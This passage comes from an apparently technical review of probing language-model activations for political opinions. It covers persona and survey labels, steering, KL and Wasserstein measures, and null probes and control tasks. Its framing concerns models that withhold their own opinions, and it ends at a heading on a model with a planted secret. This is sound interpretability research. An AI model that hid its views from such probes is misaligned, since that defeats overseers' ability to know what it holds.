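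The extra agreement can also mislead a probe. In this example, Republican personas agree more often, so activations that signal the model is about to agree help predict the Republican label. If the researcher then removes the persona and asks a question that the model is inclined to answer with "agree", the probe gives a conservative score even if the proposal is left-wing. Kim and colleagues' probes avoid this particular problem because their training prompts contain nothing to agree with.

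### The portrayed position and the model's own

The main objection to persona labels applies even when the persona is well known, never refuses and does not tend to agree. In the earlier notation, a label is the model's lean o plus an error s, but a DW-NOMINATE score does not contain o.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, one for the speaker's political position and one for the model's own lean. Across the 552 training prompts, the first varies from the position of the most liberal lawmaker to that of the most conservative. The second stays constant, because the model is the same and no prompt asks about a policy. As with the probe trained on emotion words, this probe can't learn a coordinate that never varies in training, so it learns only which position the model is voicing.

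A probe trained on other speakers could plausibly still read the model's own lean, even though that lean was absent from the training data. When a prompt sets no persona, the assistant itself is the speaker, and the first coordinate may then hold the assistant's position. The probe could read that position if the model represents it in the same way as other people's.

A first test of the reply comes from essays on contested issues that Kim and colleagues asked the models to write with no persona. They recorded the probes' scores for each token, and the scores varied in a way that made political sense. In an essay by Mistral on immigration, a probe gave liberal scores to the passage about the benefits that supporters see and conservative scores to the passage about opponents' worries.

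But this essay avoids taking a side, and the assistant's own opinion presumably didn't change halfway through. The probe's scores tracked the view that the text was describing. Averaging the scores over a balanced essay would mostly measure how much space each side got, and the result would be near zero whether or not the model leaned to one side. So when a model withholds its opinion, the probe may measure the views described in the text rather than the model's own.

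### Steering without a persona

Better support for the reply comes from changing the activations. While the models wrote, Kim and colleagues replaced each selected head's output x with

x + ασw

where w holds the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations and α sets the strength and direction of the push. They asked for a statement on each of nine issues, starting the reply with "Regarding" the issue and "I believe that". With three models, six choices of how many heads to change and seven values of α from −30 to 30, this produced 1,134 texts.

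GPT-4o rated the texts on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 texts, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten American raters, who included Democrats, Republicans and people in neither party (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers changed 64 or more heads, the correlation between α and how conservative the text was came to 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. At α = 20, Llama 2 began one text by saying that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, then wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman. The method also worked on a law and a strike that came after Llama 2's training data, with correlations of 0.479 and 0.470.

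These texts had no persona, so the direction affects what a model writes when it speaks as "I". However, adding the direction may amount to adding a persona. Telling a model to answer as a conservative would also make its statements more conservative, but it wouldn't show what opinion the model had before.

Steering also showed that a probe can predict scores from heads that have little influence on the output. Heads in Llama 2's later layers predicted lawmakers' scores well, with one in layer 26 reaching 0.84. But changing heads from layer 22 onwards had almost no effect on the text's slant (a correlation of −0.022, against 0.540 for the earlier layers).

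If the direction represented the model's own political position, steering along it should affect the model's decisions as well as its style. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, kept the DW-NOMINATE labels and tested three other tasks. In the first, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B classified each of 240 policy statements as liberal or conservative. Steering Llama 2 to the left made it call most of the statements conservative, and steering it to the right made it call them liberal, as if its own position had moved and it were judging the statements relative to that position. Qwen did the same in four of five settings. Llama 3.1 did the opposite in four of five, calling more statements liberal when steered to the left.

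The second task asked the models to rewrite the statements neutrally. Zhang reports results for Llama 2, whose rewrites leaned in the direction of the push. The third task asked the models to say, "as a liberal" or "as a conservative", whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Under the liberal persona, they overwhelmingly chose Biden at every push strength. Under the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, but pushing Llama 2 to the right made it choose Biden more often.

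The voting result is evidence against treating the direction as a general political position, but the evidence is weaker because the prompts also set a persona. In the later thesis, Zhang suggests that the persona may already fix the model's internal state so firmly that a further push has little effect. The thesis cites 2026 work by Lampinen and colleagues, in which explicit instructions made probes respond to the frame the user had set instead of to external facts. If opinion probes behave the same way, a score recorded under any role-play prompt describes the role being played.

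### Readings without a persona

If the reply to the objection is correct, the probe's reading for a model given no persona should match the lean that the model shows in its own answers. Kim and colleagues report both quantities but don't compare them.

For the readings, each model wrote 90 essays, ten on each of the nine issues, in response to neutral requests such as "Discuss abortion in the United States." The average score over all tokens, from the 96 best heads, was 0.054 for Llama 2, 0.048 for Vicuna and 0.143 for Mistral. All three are slightly to the right of zero. In the steering experiment, by contrast, the statements written with no push (α = 0) were on average more liberal than the midpoint for all three models. (The printed rating instructions run from conservative to liberal, the reverse of the published results, so the researchers must have flipped the scale. The sample texts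 fit the flipped version.)

The probe appears to put the models on the wrong side, but the comparison isn't a fair test because the prompts differed. The essays were overviews of a debate, while the statements began with "I believe that", which pushes the model to take a side. Without those words, the models might also have been less liberal.

The probe's zero is also uncertain. It marks the middle of the scale for prompts that name a lawmaker, but essay requests differ from those prompts in length, tone and subject, and any of these differences could shift every score by the same amount. A shift of 0.2 to the right would make a true lean of −0.15 appear as 0.05, close to the readings for Llama 2 and Vicuna. Tam's probe had a similar problem, scoring balanced text as slightly Republican.

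None of these studies shows that a reading taken without a persona prompt matches the model's own political lean. Nourji didn't test the probes on open questions. Zhang measured the effects of pushing the activations, but not whether readings were correct without the push. Hu and colleagues tested whether their directions could be used to identify which side a statement takes, and Kabir and colleagues compared how well models could change sides.

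In any case, averages over nine issues couldn't show whether the persona probe reads something about the model's own position, since a constant shift in the scores could create or hide a match. A researcher could instead compare individual questions, recording the score at the end of each plain question, before the model starts to hedge, and the lean of the model's answers when the same question is asked in both directions. If the scores rose and fell with the leans across a few hundred questions on the same topic, the probe would be reading something about the model's own position, even if every score was too far to the right.

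## Public-opinion surveys as labels

An opinion survey gives a separate number for each question, such as the share of American adults who favour the death penalty for murder, whereas a senator's DW-NOMINATE score covers all issues with a single number. Surveys usually break these shares down by party, age, income and religion. Researchers can use the shares as labels without asking the model anything, so the model's refusals and hedges leave no gaps in the labels.

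The shares describe the people who answered the survey. Probes can predict these shares from a model's activations considerably better than the model's own answers do. The experiments support at most the conclusion that the activations contain more information about what people think than the answers do, which doesn't establish that the model holds opinions it doesn't express.

### Three collections of survey questions

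Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a US survey series. The dataset has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of respondents overall and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

No poll reaches a perfect cross-section of the public, so Pew gives each respondent a weight, which OpinionQA uses when it adds up the answers. Suppose a poll reaches 600 graduates and 400 non-graduates, and 30 per cent of the graduates and 55 per cent of the non-graduates favour a policy. The raw share in favour is 0.40. If graduates make up only 35 per cent of the population, the weighted share is 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.46.

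Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compiled GlobalOpinionQA at Anthropic for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Each label is the unweighted proportion of a country's respondents who chose a given answer.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, wanted enough data to train language models to predict survey results. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 questions from American Trends Panel polls that OpinionQA doesn't use, and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. It covers 22 American groups and contains about 70,000 pairs of a group and a question. (Suh and colleagues put OpinionQA at about 500 questions, apparently because they count only a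 subset on contentious topics. A result "on OpinionQA" can therefore refer to collections of very different sizes.)

People refuse survey questions too, and the datasets treat these refusals differently. OpinionQA drops the "Refused" option, rescales the other shares to sum to one, and compares refusal rates separately. SubPOP's worked example keeps "Refused" as a fifth answer, and some of the GlobalOpinionQA questions that Durmus and colleagues print include "Don't know" as an option. If 45 per cent of people favour a policy, 35 per cent oppose it and 20 per cent refuse, the label for "favour" is 0.45 with refusals included and 0.56 without them. Dropping refusals assumes that the people who refused would have split like those who answered, and renormalising makes the same assumption about a model.

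The datasets also come with different ways of comparing two sets of answers. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always picks the second option is one step away from the group, and a model that always picks the last is three steps away. Dividing each distance by the maximum of 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives scores of 0.67 and 0. Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options, so both models would be equally far from the group.

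| Dataset | Surveys | Questions | Groups | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | American Trends Panel | 1,498 | 60 in the US | Wasserstein |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Global Attitudes, World Values Survey | 2,556 | Countries | Jensen-Shannon |
| SubPOP | American Trends Panel, General Social Survey | 3,362 | 22 in the US | KL divergence for training, Wasserstein for testing |

### From answer shares to a label

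One GlobalOpinionQA question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. Durmus and colleagues report the share of people in three countries who chose the economy. This example assumes that everyone else chose democracy, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Country | Chose the economy (%) | Distribution label (democracy, economy) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2 | (0.588, 0.412) | Democracy |
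| Turkey | 48.67 | (0.513, 0.487) | Democracy |
| Russia | 83.08 | (0.169, 0.831) | Economy |

The majority label gives the United States and Turkey the same value, although they differ by more than seven percentage points. If another 1.4 per cent of Turks had preferred the economy, Turkey's label would have matched Russia's, although Russia is over 30 points away. The label also hides how divided people are, so a probe trained on it has to predict "democracy" as confidently for Turkey as for a country where everyone preferred democracy.

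Distribution labels need a measure of error that works on shares. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the true distribution and q the predicted one,

KL(p, q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

where the sum runs over the answers k. The result is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows very quickly when q gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose.

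The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of only 1.35 per cent. Against the American distribution, its divergence is

0.588 × ln(0.588 / 0.9865) + 0.412 × ln(0.412 / 0.0135) ≈ −0.304 + 1.408 ≈ 1.10

The next table compares this with an even guess and with an invented probe.

| Prediction | Democracy | Economy | KL from distribution label | KL from majority label |
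|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer probabilities | 0.9865 | 0.0135 | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| Even guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Invented probe | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

The model's answer is the best of the three under the majority label but by far the worst under the distribution label. The even guess, which uses no knowledge of Americans, has a divergence about 99 per cent lower than the model's answer.

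### Probes that predict a group's answers

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, trained probes to predict how 22 American groups answer survey questions. Each prompt names a group and then asks the question. The probe is a multinomial logistic regression, which has one set of weights θ_k for each possible answer and turns the activations x into a distribution:

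q_k = exp(θ_k · x) / Σ_j exp(θ_j · x)

The researchers trained a separate probe at each layer and compared both its predictions and the model's own answer probabilities with the group's real answers. The probes matched people's answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the model's outputs did. This gain was competitive with that from retraining the model on survey data, and took about a three-hundredth of the computation. The probes improved rapidly in the middle layers.

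Papernotes' summary of *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* gives more detailed figures, but it is machine-written and so less reliable than the paper's abstract. It reports the improvement as a fall in KL divergence, which for Llama 3.1 8B was 66 per cent on questions with two options and 52 per cent on questions with three. It also reports that most of the increase in accuracy occurs at about layers 10 to 15, out of 32, with no loss afterwards.

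A fall in KL divergence is hard to interpret without knowing how inaccurate the model's outputs were to begin with. Suh and colleagues measured this for somewhat older models on OpinionQA, using the Wasserstein distance. When the prompt named the group in a question-and-answer format, Mistral-7B's answers were on average 0.153 from people's answers. An even spread over the options scored 0.178, and a second sample of the same people would have scored 0.031. Mistral's score was therefore only 17 per cent of the way from that of an even spread to the best achievable. A probe can improve a lot on outputs like these by learning that people usually disagree, without learning anything about a particular group or question.

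Jahanparast and colleagues trace the gap between probes and outputs to the unembedding, the matrix that converts the last layer's vector into a probability for every possible next token. In the experiment that Papernotes describes, they retrained only Llama's unembedding on survey answers. The outputs' divergence fell by 61.8 per cent on two-option questions and 46.4 per cent on three-option ones. This was 75 to 78 per cent of the improvement from a method that adjusts weights throughout the model.

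The experiment confirms that the information reaches the last layer, but it is less independent of the probe result than it seems. If u_A and u_B are the matrix's weights for the letters A and B, the model's probability of A, given that it picks one of the two, is

exp(u_A · x) / (exp(u_A · x) + exp(u_B · x))

This is the probe's formula with u in place of θ, so retraining the matrix on survey answers is close to fitting another probe at the last layer. The retrained matrix could therefore learn anything from the labels that the first probe could.

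The researchers also changed the activations. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the attention heads that are active mainly when the prompt names a particular group. They then manipulated those features to move the model's answers towards or away from that group's. According to Papernotes, the average score over 17 pairs of groups was 0.44, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the answers became identical to the model's usual answers for the second group. The strongest effect, 0.94, came from shifting the answers for people who had not finished high school towards those for college graduates. They left out changes between ideological groups because too few features were specific to those groups.

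These scores are relative to the model's own predictions, not to survey results. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so for a single pair a score of 0.44 means that steering moves the model's answer about a quarter of the way from its prediction for one group to its prediction for the other. If a model predicted 60 per cent support among Southerners and 64 per cent among Northeasterners, steering would move its answer for Southerners to about 61 per cent. The experiment shows that the features affect what the model predicts about groups, but it doesn't test whether they affect any view the model would give as its own.

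### Knowledge of groups and knowledge of questions

A probe could score well on survey labels without distinguishing between groups. If 80 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans support a proposal, a probe that predicts 75 per cent for both is off by only five points for each.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested this on the base version of Mistral-7B, using OpinionQA's answers for 169 groups defined by two characteristics, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Probes trained on all but one group of a given type predicted the answers of the group left out. Their predictions were 22 to 30 per cent closer to the survey answers than the model's outputs were. Overconfident outputs don't fully explain this gap. For groups defined by age and party, adjusting how sharply the outputs concentrated on one option reduced their average Wasserstein distance to the survey answers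 only from 0.300 to 0.298.

Robbani then compared the probes with a baseline that ignores the group and predicts the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question. For age and party, this baseline's distance was 0.133, against 0.211 for the probe. For education and income, it was 0.135 against 0.234.

Robbani then ranked the groups on each question by their predicted answers and compared that ranking with the real one. The rank correlation was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the probe that read the whole layer, and between 0.06 and 0.11 for the model's own answers. Even with the survey's sampling error, a correlation of at least 0.81 was possible. The probe was no better than the model's own answers at predicting which groups would be more in favour, so its advantage came from predicting how people in general answer each question.

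The result may not apply fully to Jahanparast and colleagues' probes. Robbani's probes were trained on other groups' answers to the same questions, whereas Papernotes describes the ICLR tests as using new questions. A probe cannot have learned the average answer to a question that wasn't in its training data, but it can still learn general patterns, such as that most people say they favour lower prices and few choose the most extreme option. A comparison probe trained on prompts that name no group would show how much of the 52 to 66 per cent depends on information about groups.

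Robbani did find that Mistral represents similarities between groups. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how much their survey answers differed on average and how far apart the model's activations for them were, then correlated the two sets of distances. At the best attention heads, the correlation was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, after correcting for having picked the best of 1,024 heads. For race and religion, it was between 0.21 and 0.32. The model seems to represent roughly which Americans resemble each other across hundreds of questions, but not precisely enough to show how each group answers a particular one.

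The model's outputs barely depend on the identity given in the prompt. When Robbani replaced the whole identity with another, the predicted answers changed by about 0.004, while the average error was about 0.37. For an instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the change was 3.9 per cent of its error. These measurements use the probabilities of answer letters, so free text might respond more strongly.

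### Stated percentages and answer probabilities

Researchers can also ask a model directly what it knows about public opinion. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked models to write out the percentage of a group that would choose each answer, and called the result the knowledge distribution. They called the probabilities of the answer letters the behaviour distribution, because these determine which option the model picks.

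The percentages a model states often differ from the probabilities it assigns to the answers. Liu and colleagues asked three models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, to predict the answers of people in the 66 countries and regions of the World Values Survey. On average, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the model's most probable answer on 37 per cent of questions.

The stated percentages matched people's answers better than the answer probabilities did, scoring 0.843 to 0.875 rather than 0.765 to 0.804 on the scale that Santurkar and colleagues introduced. But the two were about equally good at identifying the most popular answer. The stated percentages scored higher because they were only slightly more spread out than people's answers, while the answer probabilities were far more concentrated.

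A prediction that spreads its percentages evenly across the answers will match any country whose people are evenly divided. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia's answers are close to an even spread. The researchers don't rule out a real similarity of opinion, but the score can't distinguish that from an even spread produced by a model that doesn't know the answers.

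They also propose mixing the two distributions:

D = w × (answer probabilities) + (1 − w) × (stated percentages)

Suppose the answer probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the stated percentages are 40 and 60. If the mixture gives the answer probabilities a weight of w, A's probability is 0.4 + 0.5w, so A becomes the top answer once w exceeds 0.2. Across six models and three datasets, mixing raised agreement with the model's most probable answer from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent, but it also raised the average distance from people's answers from 28.8 to 33.8 per cent.

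That mixture makes a poor label for a withheld opinion, though it may be a good compromise for simulating a survey. The stated percentages are estimates about people, while the answer probabilities come from a forced choice and have the usual first-token problems. A probe trained on the mixture would learn both, and the researcher couldn't separate them afterwards.

### Knowing an opinion and holding one

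A probe that predicts Russians' survey answers better than a model's outputs do has found better information about Russians, which doesn't reveal the model's own opinion. Similarly, a political scientist may know that 83 per cent of Russians put the economy ahead of democracy, and may give a less accurate figure from memory than their notes would support, but neither fact reveals which of the two the political scientist prefers.

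The probes in these experiments give a separate prediction for each of 22 groups on every question. If a probe predicts that 70 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans support a policy, both figures may be accurate, but the procedure does not identify either as the model's own view.

In the survey experiments, the model's answers predict a group's opinions less accurately than the probe does. This gap doesn't show that the model is withholding an opinion, because a model can predict badly without withholding anything. To establish withholding, a researcher would have to find conditions in which the model adopts the probe's answer as its own position.

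Naming a group in the question gets round a model's hedging. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It gave "Depends on the situation" a probability of 67.3 per cent and wrote that it had no personal beliefs on such issues. Asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave "Morally unacceptable" 73.9 per cent and explained that Russians are conservative. Only about 31 per cent of Russians in the survey chose that answer. The hedge disappeared because the question was now about Russians, and the model answered with a stereotype of them.

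A better argument for the inference assumes that the model's lean on a question usually resembles what most people think, perhaps because the model learned both from the same text. If the activations contain only a vague estimate of public opinion, a probe trained on survey labels will predict better by using the model's lean as well. Part of its output would then come from the lean, even though no label recorded it. Robbani found that the probe mostly captures broad answers to each question and little about groups, which is at least compatible with this.

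A correlation between a model's lean and public opinion is least useful where people disagree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gave 25 models descriptions of situations with a choice of how to behave. Where people split about evenly, the average model's own answers still agreed more than 91 per cent of the time, and answers from different models agreed more than 83 per cent of the time. Most models matched people more closely as people approached consensus.

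If opinions on policies follow the same pattern, the model would nearly always take the same side on many questions with a survey label of 0.5. Those labels would be wrong by about 0.4, and the survey can't show whether they are too high or too low. The labels would be most accurate on questions that almost everyone answers alike, where a model has the least reason to withhold its opinion.

Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity. They explain in a footnote that they regard language models as reflecting the opinions of the people involved in designing them, not as having opinions of their own.

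### Errors in the surveys themselves

Survey labels are imperfect even as records of what people think, and a probe can learn their errors. OpinionQA and SubPOP cover only the United States. GlobalOpinionQA covers many countries but reduces each to an average, which hides disagreement within countries. Labels for small groups are also noisy. The median group in Robbani's data had 132 respondents, so a share of 50 per cent in a group that size has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points.

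How the language of a prompt affects a model's answers is unsettled. When Durmus and colleagues translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, their model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. But Liu, Kaneko and Chu found in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2026) that prompting models in the questionnaire's language moved them towards the country's opinions more effectively than existing prompting methods. The two studies used different models, and Durmus and colleagues relied on their model to translate the questions. Either way, a probe trained only on English prompts may partly learn how English text describes other countries.

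Liu and colleagues also found that models match current public opinion better than the opinions recorded in earlier surveys. Labels from an old poll therefore understate how well a model matches current opinion. For a question such as presidential approval, the label may refer to a different president or a different stage of the same presidency.

Question wording affects people as well as models. In the World Values Survey, people say whether they agree that employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. People's tendency to agree with statements inflates the label. Researchers can correct for this only if the survey also included the opposite statement, and pollsters rarely have room for both versions of every question.

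Multiple choice also limits what people can express, since someone who supports the death penalty only for mass murder has to choose between "favour" and "oppose". The format influences models' answers too, even when the prompt names a demographic group. *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (2024) collected 156,240 responses from six models to the Political Compass statements and found that adding demographic details to the prompts sometimes narrowed the difference between multiple-choice and open answers and sometimes widened it.

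Survey results may also be in a model's training data, because polling organisations publish them and newspapers repeat them. A probe that predicts the share of Americans who favour the death penalty may be detecting a figure the model memorised from a news report. Suh and colleagues think training text rarely pairs a group explicitly with its answers, so memorisation may explain national figures better than those for small groups. Questions from surveys published after the model's training ended would avoid the problem.

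People don't always tell interviewers what they think. One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether men make better business executives than women. Someone who believes they do may disagree, refuse to answer, or choose "Don't know" to avoid looking prejudiced. The label then records what people are willing to say, and a probe that reproduces it exactly will also reproduce any difference between what they say and what they believe.

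### Uses for survey data

Surveys are still useful for studying withheld opinions if respondents' answers aren't used as the labels. The questions are the simplest part to reuse. Experts chose the topics, worded the questions to avoid ambiguity, and wrote a fixed set of answers for each. A researcher can ask the model these questions in several neutral wordings and in both directions, then train a probe on the model's answers. Respondents' answers, including any errors in them, then have no effect on the probe.

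Survey answers also supply a scale on which to report results. Suppose neutral wordings give a model's support for a policy as 0.64, and the survey gives 0.70 for Democrats and 0.40 for Republicans. The model's position is then

(0.64 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.8

or four fifths of the way from Republicans to Democrats. This is easier to understand than a probe's raw output, and it allows comparisons between questions. The scale breaks down when the two parties hardly differ, because a small error in any of the three figures then produces a large change in the result.

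The third use of survey answers is to check whether a probe meant to read the model's opinions is detecting the majority's opinions instead. Suppose the model and the American majority take the same side on 160 of 200 questions. A probe that detects only the majority's view would get the model's side right on 80 per cent of the questions, but wrong on all of the other 40. Reporting accuracy on those 40 separately shows whose view the probe detects.

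## Testing what a probe has learned from its labels

A researcher who suspects that a probe has learned the majority's opinion instead of the model's can test it on questions where the two disagree. Labels from other sources introduce other confounds, such as a habit of agreeing, a character's contempt or the pleasantness of a word. Scoring the probe on held-out questions does not reveal these confounds, because the held-out labels come from the same source and share them.

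### Null probes

Even a perfect score can be worthless when there are few examples. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (March 2026), Frank trained ridge probes on nine open-weight models to recognise prompts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Of the 48 prompts, 24 covered six such subjects, including Tiananmen Square and Tibet, and 24 were matched prompts on other subjects. The probes classified every prompt correctly at every layer tested, but Frank scored them on the prompts used to train them.

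Frank then trained null probes on Qwen3-8B to tell food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, with 16 prompts for each pair. These probes also scored 100 per cent, so a perfect score on political prompts does not show that the model represents politics in a special way. Frank also shuffled the political labels at random 200 times. The probes still reached 100 per cent from layer 3 onwards, although the shuffled labels no longer described the prompts.

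A linear probe on Qwen3-8B can fit any set of 48 labels exactly, unless one prompt's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. The probe's weights w have to satisfy 48 equations of the form a'w = y, where a is a prompt's activations and y is its label. Each prompt's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so there are 4,096 unknowns. The same is true on a smaller scale of two prompts with three coordinates each, such as (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 2), which can be fitted to any pair of labels.

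| Labels | Weights that fit them |
|---|---|
| +1, −1 | (1, −2, 0) |
| −1, +1 | (−1, 2, 0) |
| +1, +1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| −1, −1 | (−1, 0, 0) |

The ridge penalty shrinks the outputs slightly, but the classification depends only on their signs. The same applies to an opinion probe trained on a few hundred questions, so its accuracy on those questions does not show what it has learned.

### Holding out a whole topic

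Frank also trained the probes on five of the six subjects and tested them on the sixth. At each model's best layer, average accuracy ranged from 93.8 to 100 per cent across eight models. With shuffled labels, accuracy in cross-validation was about 50 per cent, which is chance. In April, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reported the contrast as 91 to 100 per cent for political probes against chance for null probes.

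The test sets were tiny. The March paper gives their size as 2 to 8 prompts, but the subject counts it lists add up to only 24 prompts, and some of its scores are impossible with so few. The scores of 88 and 94 per cent match 7 out of 8 and 15 out of 16, so the sets probably held 4 to 16 prompts. Even at that size, one mistake on an eight-prompt subject lowers a model's average by about two points, so the ranking of the models means little.

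The choice of layer matters more. Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results, then checked the average accuracy over a band of middle and late layers fixed in advance. For six of the eight models, the two figures were within six points of each other. Accuracy fell from 94.8 to 78.8 per cent for GLM-4 and from 99.0 to 83.3 per cent for Phi-4, though both remained well above chance.

Testing a probe on a held-out topic can reveal whether it has only memorised individual prompts or learned the vocabulary of one subject, but not whether it relies on something all the topics share. All six of Frank's sensitive subjects concern China or its government, and the matched prompts do not. A probe that detected only whether a prompt was about China could therefore pass without representing political sensitivity. Prompts about uncontroversial Chinese subjects, such as cooking or geography, would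 help to separate sensitivity from subject matter.

A researcher could train an opinion probe on taxes, health and immigration and hold out everything about crime and punishment. If the probe then predicts the labels on the death penalty, parole and sentencing, it has learned something general. That could be the model's political lean, but it could equally be a tendency to agree that affects its answers on all four subjects.

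### Control tasks

Frank credits the idea of null probes to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

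A linear probe identified 97.2 per cent of the real labels and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network identified 97.3 per cent of the real labels and 92.8 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The network's high score on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network scored nearly as high on labels that had nothing to do with grammar.

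Probes could learn to predict Hewitt and Liang's random labels on new sentences because the same words recurred. Opinion datasets have the same weakness if they contain several wordings of each question. When some wordings are in the training set and others are in the test set, a probe can identify the question and output the label it was trained on. A researcher can measure this effect by giving each question a random label that all its wordings share, or prevent it by keeping all wordings of a question in the same set.

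Two papers question selectivity as a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random task looks nothing like natural language, since a word such as "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and that the best model for it is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that appeared the least selective of those compared because it scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that activations, which contain the identity of each word, for instance, may contain the information needed for the random task.

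An opinion probe can be highly selective while predicting a by-product in the labels instead of the opinion, if the activations also encode that by-product. High selectivity is therefore not proof that the activations encode the target property, though it indicates this according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

A control is more useful when it targets one suspected by-product. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's chain of reasoning help the model recover a correct answer. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate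 at each position but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The same shuffle works on the contaminated labels from the two-coordinate example, which were o + 0.5c, the lean plus half the contentiousness. The two contentious questions have labels of 1.5 and −0.5, and the two uncontentious ones have labels of 0.5 and −1.5. Shuffling within each pair leaves average labels of 0.5 for the contentious questions and −0.5 for the others. A probe trained on those averages has weights of (0, 0.5), compared with (1, 0.5) for the original. From this comparison, the researcher learns that the original probe detects more than contentiousness, and how much contentiousness affects its output. The shuffle doesn't remove the contamination from the original probe, and it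 can only reveal by-products that the researcher has thought to group by.

### Training on one source and scoring on another

A researcher who can't list every by-product can compare label sources that are likely to have different by-products. Suppose the same few hundred policy questions have labels from forced choices, neutral prefills and worked examples. The researcher trains one probe on each set of labels, using activations from the plain question, then correlates each probe's predictions on held-out questions with all three sets of labels. The figures in this table are invented.

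| Model | Probe trained on | Forced-choice labels | Prefill labels | Worked-example labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forced choice | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| A | Prefill | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| A | Worked examples | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| B | Forced choice | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | Prefill | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| B | Worked examples | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Every probe's predictions correlate at 0.85 with the kind of label it was trained on, so someone with a single label source could not tell the two models apart. Model A's probes also predict the labels from the other two methods, which suggests that all three methods bring out the same lean. Model B's probes fail to predict the other methods' labels, so each has mostly learned the effects of its own method.

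The ratio between the two correlations has a simple meaning under some assumptions. Let each label be o + s + e, where o is the lean, s is a by-product that the activations encode and e is unpredictable. Suppose that each probe predicts o + s perfectly, that the three parts are unrelated and equally large in every source, and that different sources have unrelated by-products. Then

correlation with another source / correlation with own source = var(o) / (var(o) + var(s))

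For model A this is 0.68/0.85 = 0.80, so the lean accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in each probe's predictions. The figure for model B is about 12 per cent. Model B may still have a lean, but these probes measure it poorly.

The formula overestimates the lean when sources share a by-product. Forced choices and two-option prefills both list the answers, and if the researcher always lists "favour" first, a preference for the first answer can carry over from one to the other. (The pairwise check on elicited numbers was weak for a similar reason, since worked examples produced both sets of answers.) At least one source should therefore use a quite different format, such as free essays that a judge model labels by side.

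Survey labels are worth adding to the table for the opposite reason: they aren't supposed to contain the model's lean. If a probe trained on Americans' survey answers also predicts all three sets of model labels at 0.68, what the three sets share in model A could be public opinion. Persona labels are harder to add because a DW-NOMINATE score belongs to a lawmaker, not a question. A persona probe can be scored on the policy questions, but testing a forced-choice probe against persona labels would mean scoring it on lawmakers.

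Correlations also do not detect a constant shift in the labels, so the researcher should separately count how often the predictions and the other labels have the same sign.

### A model with a planted secret

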